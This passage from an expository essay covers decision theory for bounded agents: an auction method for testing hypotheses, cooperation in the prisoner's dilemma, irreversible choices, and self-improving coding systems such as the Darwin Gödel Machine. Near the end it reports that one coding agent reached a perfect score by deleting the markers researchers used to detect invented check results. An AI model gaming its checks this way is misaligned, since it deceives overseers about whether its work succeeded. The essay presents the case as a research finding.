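Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet both requirements. It holds an auction among the hypotheses in each round, a little like the market used in logical induction:

1. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round.
2. It bids the reward it promises, or the balance of its account if that is lower.
3. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the bid as its own estimate.
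4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis that delivers less than it promises soon runs out of money and can't outbid the others. The allowance lets it bid again later. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the algorithm hands out only about 24 units to all hypotheses combined in the first million rounds. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so over those rounds it overestimates by at most 0.000024 per round on average.

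The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis.

### What the agent is sure to earn

Several theorems describe how well any agent that meets the requirements will do, assuming its list includes every hypothesis a computer can apply within the time limit.

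If the agent can quickly find an option in each round that guarantees some reward, then in the long run it earns, on average, at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. So if it can always decline a bet, it can't lose money forever to someone who keeps offering it bad ones. It also earns at least the average value of any option whose rewards are random, or merely look random to an agent with its computing power, as digits far along in π seem to.

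Another theorem is about games between two such agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. Each player can guarantee at least 1/3 by defecting.

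Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each agent earns at least this guaranteed amount in the long run. They also prove that, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1/3, some pair of these agents will settle into a pattern as close to it as you like. Two agents can therefore learn to cooperate nearly all the time. This is surprising because each agent cares only about its reward in the current round, so neither is cooperating to avoid later punishment.

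The proof relies on the timing of the tests. Suppose both agents estimate a reward of 1/2 and, in 90% of rounds, cooperate without testing anything. In each remaining round, one agent tests a hypothesis that promises more than 1/2 while the other defects. The testing agent then earns at most 1/3, so the record of every such hypothesis keeps getting worse. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 would have earned at least that much in a round where the other agent cooperated, but the agents never test it in those rounds.

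These biased tests meet the requirements, so the theorem is little help in predicting what two agents that learned separately would do. It shows that cooperation is possible, but it is equally consistent with each agent getting barely more than 1/3.

### When there is only one choice

By design, the theory doesn't account for how a choice affects later rounds. Suppose an agent can save or spend in each round. Saving pays 0.8 if the agent saved in the previous round and 0.2 if it spent, and spending always pays 0.1 more than saving would. An agent that always saves earns 0.8 a round. But a hypothesis that recommends spending can always predict exactly what spending pays, so the agent has to spend in nearly every round and earns about 0.3. Treating a whole year as one round would avoid this, but the agent would then learn from only one result a year.

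The requirements also apply only in the limit. As with logical induction, an agent could choose absurdly for the first trillion rounds and still meet them. In the auction, learning can take a long time. Suppose hypothesis number 1 reliably earns 0.4, number 1,000 would reliably earn 0.9, and no others matter. With the allowance of 1/(n × i²), number 1,000 can't bid more than 0.4 until a round whose number has over 170,000 digits. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would cut the wait to about 40 billion rounds, but the agent could then overestimate by up to about 0.003 per round over the first million rounds.

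Oesterheld and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't determine what odds to accept in a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and they say that no theory can do this in practice. They don't prove this, but any standard based only on an agent's long-run results can't be used to evaluate a single bet. If they mean that no general rule could set the right odds for every unproved claim, they are probably right. Some odds are still more reasonable than others, since treating primes as random gives strong grounds for betting that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

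One way to make a single choice is to find a series of similar choices and use a method that does well on them. You will never see the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, but computers have calculated trillions of earlier digits, and a method that values a bet on each one at 0.5 would have done well. That record is a good reason to take a sure 0.6 over a bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, even if you are only offered the choice once.

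It is less clear which series to use for Goldbach's conjecture. One option is all claims about whole numbers that survived very long calculations, but these include Mertens's conjecture, which turned out to be false. The record should be better for the narrower series of claims where the random model also makes exceptions extremely unlikely. The theory has no rule for choosing between the two series.

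Irreversible choices are a more serious problem, because some tests can't be repeated. Suppose a hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for drinking from an unlabelled bottle. Each failed test lowers its record by at most 1, so to keep rejecting it forever, the agent would have to drink from such bottles infinitely often. The theory assumes there is always another round. An agent that could die, or enter a state it can't leave, needs some other reason to reject the hypothesis, such as experiments on copies or a proof.

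An agent's designers can do some of this work before the agent has to choose. For example, designers looking for a bounded-optimal program can compare candidates in simulations where mistakes are harmless. But they then have to trust that the simulations are enough like the real choice.

### Replacing proof with testing

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a system that rewrites its own code, as Schmidhuber's machine does. It tests the changes instead of proving that they are improvements. The researchers considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes.

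The system works on coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools for reading and editing files. The language model stays the same, and only the program around it changes. The system starts with one agent and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent looks at records of tasks it failed and edits its own code to produce a new agent.
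3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The system keeps weaker agents because their descendants may turn out better. After 80 rounds, its best agents scored much higher than the one it started with.

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects | 20.0% | 50.0% |
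| Polyglot, which uses exercises in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Some of the gain could be luck, because the best of many scores tends to overstate ability. If eighty equally good agents each solved about half of 200 tasks, the best score would on average be up to about 9 points above their true ability, which is too little to explain a rise of 30 points.

Here, researchers can give every new agent the same tasks, run it in isolation and discard it if it fails, so Schmidhuber's argument that a single test could use up a machine's whole life doesn't apply. These conditions also remove much of the danger of biased tests, but they don't hold for an agent whose actions have lasting effects on the world.

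A test also shows only that an agent did well by the test's own measure. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing the results of checks they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results. Requiring proof wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because an agent that had to prove its changes useful could exploit a badly written utility function in the same way.

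Even a success achieved without cheating may depend on the conditions of the test. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a genetic algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used in 2002 to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein argue that we also need to understand why an algorithm should make good decisions in situations that nobody anticipated. A test score can't replace that understanding, even though the understanding needn't be a complete proof.

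The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests measure how well an agent writes code now, not how good its descendants will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reports that the two can differ and proposes judging an agent by its descendants' scores. An agent that scores 40% and has offspring that score 50% would then be a better parent than one that scores 45% and has offspring that score 30%. Schmidhuber, a coauthor, used a similar method before the Gödel machine. That earlier method undid changes that hadn't led to faster rewards over the learner's life so far. Both methods can judge a change only by the descendants or rewards that have already appeared.

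Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine what guarantees are still possible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* starts from the premise that Löb's theorem prevents a system from fully certifying its successor. It requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps, which would not cover a fault that appears later.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers systems that propose changes to themselves and must pass a check before adopting them. If the programs and the evaluation have no limits, no check can guarantee both reliability and progress in every case. As with the theorems about verifying alignment, this result doesn't rule out guarantees for a particular system. Designers can recover guarantees by limiting how long the evaluation runs and how many changes the system can propose. These guarantees apply only within those limits, so a system that outgrew them would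 need a new check.
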